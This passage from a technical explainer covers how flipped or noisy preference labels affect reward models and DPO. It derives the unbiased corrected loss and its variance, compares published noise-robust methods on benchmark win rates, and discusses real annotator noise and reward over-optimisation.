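The best gain increased linearly with √(log M). For the smallest reward model, this fit explained 99.2% of the variation without noise and 95.1% with it. The trend therefore persisted under noise, though a curve in log M fitted the noisy results equally well. Such growth is very slow, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises √(log M) by only 40%.

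A good fit shows that the curve kept its shape, not its height. Aouad and colleagues plot the rewards from both datasets but give no figure for how much reward the noise cost. Their theory allows for a substantial loss. In a simplified model where rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, they prove that

gain ≤ s · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2qM) } )

where K is the limit on the policy's divergence from the starting model and q is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. This upper bound is the same for clean and noisy labels. They also prove that a policy can reach a fixed fraction of this growth, but with noisy labels the guaranteed fraction depends on the noise level.

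### Correcting for a known rate of flipped labels

Many experiments add the constant error rate from earlier, reversing each label with probability p on top of the Bradley-Terry noise.

With the usual loss, flipped labels bias the learned preferences towards indifference. Suppose A would beat B 90% of the time if no labels were flipped. If each label is flipped with probability p = 20%, A wins only 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the recorded comparisons. The learned difference in reward falls from 2.20 to 1.05, and collecting more labels doesn't correct this. Larger differences shrink by a larger factor, so the rewards also lose their correct proportions, although A still ranks above B.

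Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, remove this bias. Let L be the loss for the label as recorded and L′ the loss for the opposite label. The corrected loss is

[ (1 − p) · L − p · L′ ] / (1 − 2p)

To see why it works, let L_true be the loss for the correct label and L_false the loss for the wrong one. The recorded label is correct with probability 1 − p and wrong with probability p, so the numerator averages

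(1 − p) · [(1 − p) · L_true − p · L_false] + p · [(1 − p) · L_false − p · L_true]

The L_false terms cancel, leaving (1 − 2p) · L_true. Dividing by 1 − 2p gives exactly the loss that clean labels would have produced. The same formula works for DPO and reward models. *Generative Bayesian Optimization* (Oliveira, Steinberg and Bonilla, 2025) uses it for searches with numerical measurements, where measurement noise can reverse the order of two options.

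The correction becomes unstable as p approaches one half. A flip swaps L and L′, which differ by the model's predicted difference in reward, h, so flips add a variance of p(1 − p)h²/(1 − 2p)² to the loss. The table shows this variance for h = 1, along with Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' rough estimate of how many times as much data the method needs, 1/(1 − 2p)².

| Flip rate p | Weight on recorded label | Weight on opposite label | Added variance | Data needed, relative to clean labels |
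|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.13 | −0.13 | 0.14 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.44 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 3 | −2 | 6 | 25 |
| 45% | 5.5 | −4.5 | 25 | 100 |

When 45% of the labels are flipped, the loss subtracts one large number from another to recover a small difference, so a few chance flips can overwhelm it. At 50%, the labels contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

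The correction is also right only on average. A large network is shown each pair once and may be able to fit every label, including the flipped ones. The corrected loss makes this problem worse in one respect, because it keeps falling as the recorded winner's lead grows, even after the model ranks that winner first.

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by building the flips into the link function. Its loss is equivalent to giving the recorded winner a probability of (1 − p) · σ(h) + p · σ(−h), which is the lapse model with a logistic curve. A label that strongly contradicts the model then has almost no effect, since a flip can explain it.

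In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) instead estimate a separate weight for each comparison. A weight of 1 keeps the label as given, one half removes its influence, and 0 reverses it. They also prove that finding every flipped label among n comparisons, with one label each, requires differences in reward of about log n. For 20,000 comparisons, that is a difference of nearly 10, at which the better answer would lose only about one comparison in 20,000.

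### Results at different flip rates

Luo and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 20,000 comparisons, with some of the labels flipped at random. The table shows how often another reward model scored this model's answers higher than those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. A rate of 50% means the two were equally good.

| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
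|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' correction, given the true rate | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO, which corrects each comparison | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Luo and colleagues' method | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Knowing the exact flip rate recovered only part of the loss. The two methods that adjust each comparison separately did about as well with 30% of labels flipped as with 10%. They also beat ordinary DPO with no added flips, with scores of 53.8% and 52.8%, so part of their advantage is unrelated to the added noise. Luo and colleagues' method also didn't identify the flips very accurately, since at most half of the labels it treated as unreliable had been flipped.

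Wang and colleagues tested higher rates on dialogue data with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. GPT-5 compared the results with the starting model's answers. Each reward model picked one of 20 answers written by the starting model.

| Method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, usual loss | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Reward model, Wang and colleagues' loss | 67.6% | 61.8% | 58.2% |
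| Ordinary DPO | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| DPO with Wang and colleagues' loss | 83.4% | 81.2% | 73.0% |

In these tests, a 20% flip rate therefore does moderate damage, and a 40% flip rate removes most of the benefit of ordinary training. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) similarly reports that ordinary DPO's win rate falls by 8.7% at a 20% flip rate.

Flips that follow a pattern are harder to correct. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) made the flips depend on the length of the answers. At flip rates of 20% and above, Dr. DPO, a method designed for noisy labels, did worse than ordinary DPO. In one of Luo and colleagues' simulations, the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. Their method had the lowest error of those tested, but its error was still three times as large as with correct labels.

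### How noisy real labels are

Wang and colleagues, citing a 2024 study by Gao, Alon and Metzler, say that 20–40% of the pairs in real preference datasets are noisy. If that is right, the datasets in these tests were already noisy before any labels were flipped. If 20% of a dataset's labels are already wrong, flipping 40% of all labels at random makes 44% wrong, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

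This figure does not directly measure how often annotators agree. Two annotators who err independently at rates of 20–40% would agree on 52–68% of pairs, as would one person's repeated answers. Real agreement could be lower if annotators have different tastes, or higher if they share biases, and shared errors would do more harm than independent ones. Asking the same annotators to judge some pairs again would help separate these cases.

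### Training against a wrong reward

Training a policy on an inaccurate reward model steers it towards answers that the model scores too highly. Suppose the true rewards of 20 answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and each answer's score includes an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and the same standard deviation. On average, the top-scoring answer will have a score 2.64 above the mean but a true reward only 1.32 above it. With perfect scores, the top answer's true reward would average 1.87 above the mean.

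Independent errors of this kind reduce the gain without making it negative. The gain can become negative if the errors are largest for unusual answers, because a policy strongly optimised for reward will produce those answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that the true reward at first rises with the square root of the divergence from the starting model, then levels off or falls. Researchers call the decline over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues' bound suggests that the policy's distance from the starting model should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

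Over-optimisation can happen even when every label is correct, because a reward model can still be wrong if it has seen too few comparisons or is too small to represent what people want. To measure the part due to noise, an experimenter has to change only the labels. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues did this with a model that wrote positive film reviews. When the model was trained through a reward model on clean labels, it earned an average reward of 0.99. With 40% of the labels flipped, the average fell to 0.78, and correcting the loss function for the noise raised it to 0.94. In this simple task, noise caused the whole drop of 0.21, and the correction recovered about three-quarters of it.

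The outcome was worse in Wang and colleagues' test at 40%. The reward model's picks won only 43.9% of comparisons with the starting model's default answers, so the system would have done better without the reward model. The reward model may have learned to prefer bad answers, or it may have picked almost at random from the 20 answers, if the default answers were better than a typical one of them.

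Systematic errors are the most dangerous kind for a policy. If annotators wrongly favour long answers, the reward model learns that preference, and the policy trained on it produces longer answers. As with the corrupted duels in the previous section, more labels with the same bias won't help.
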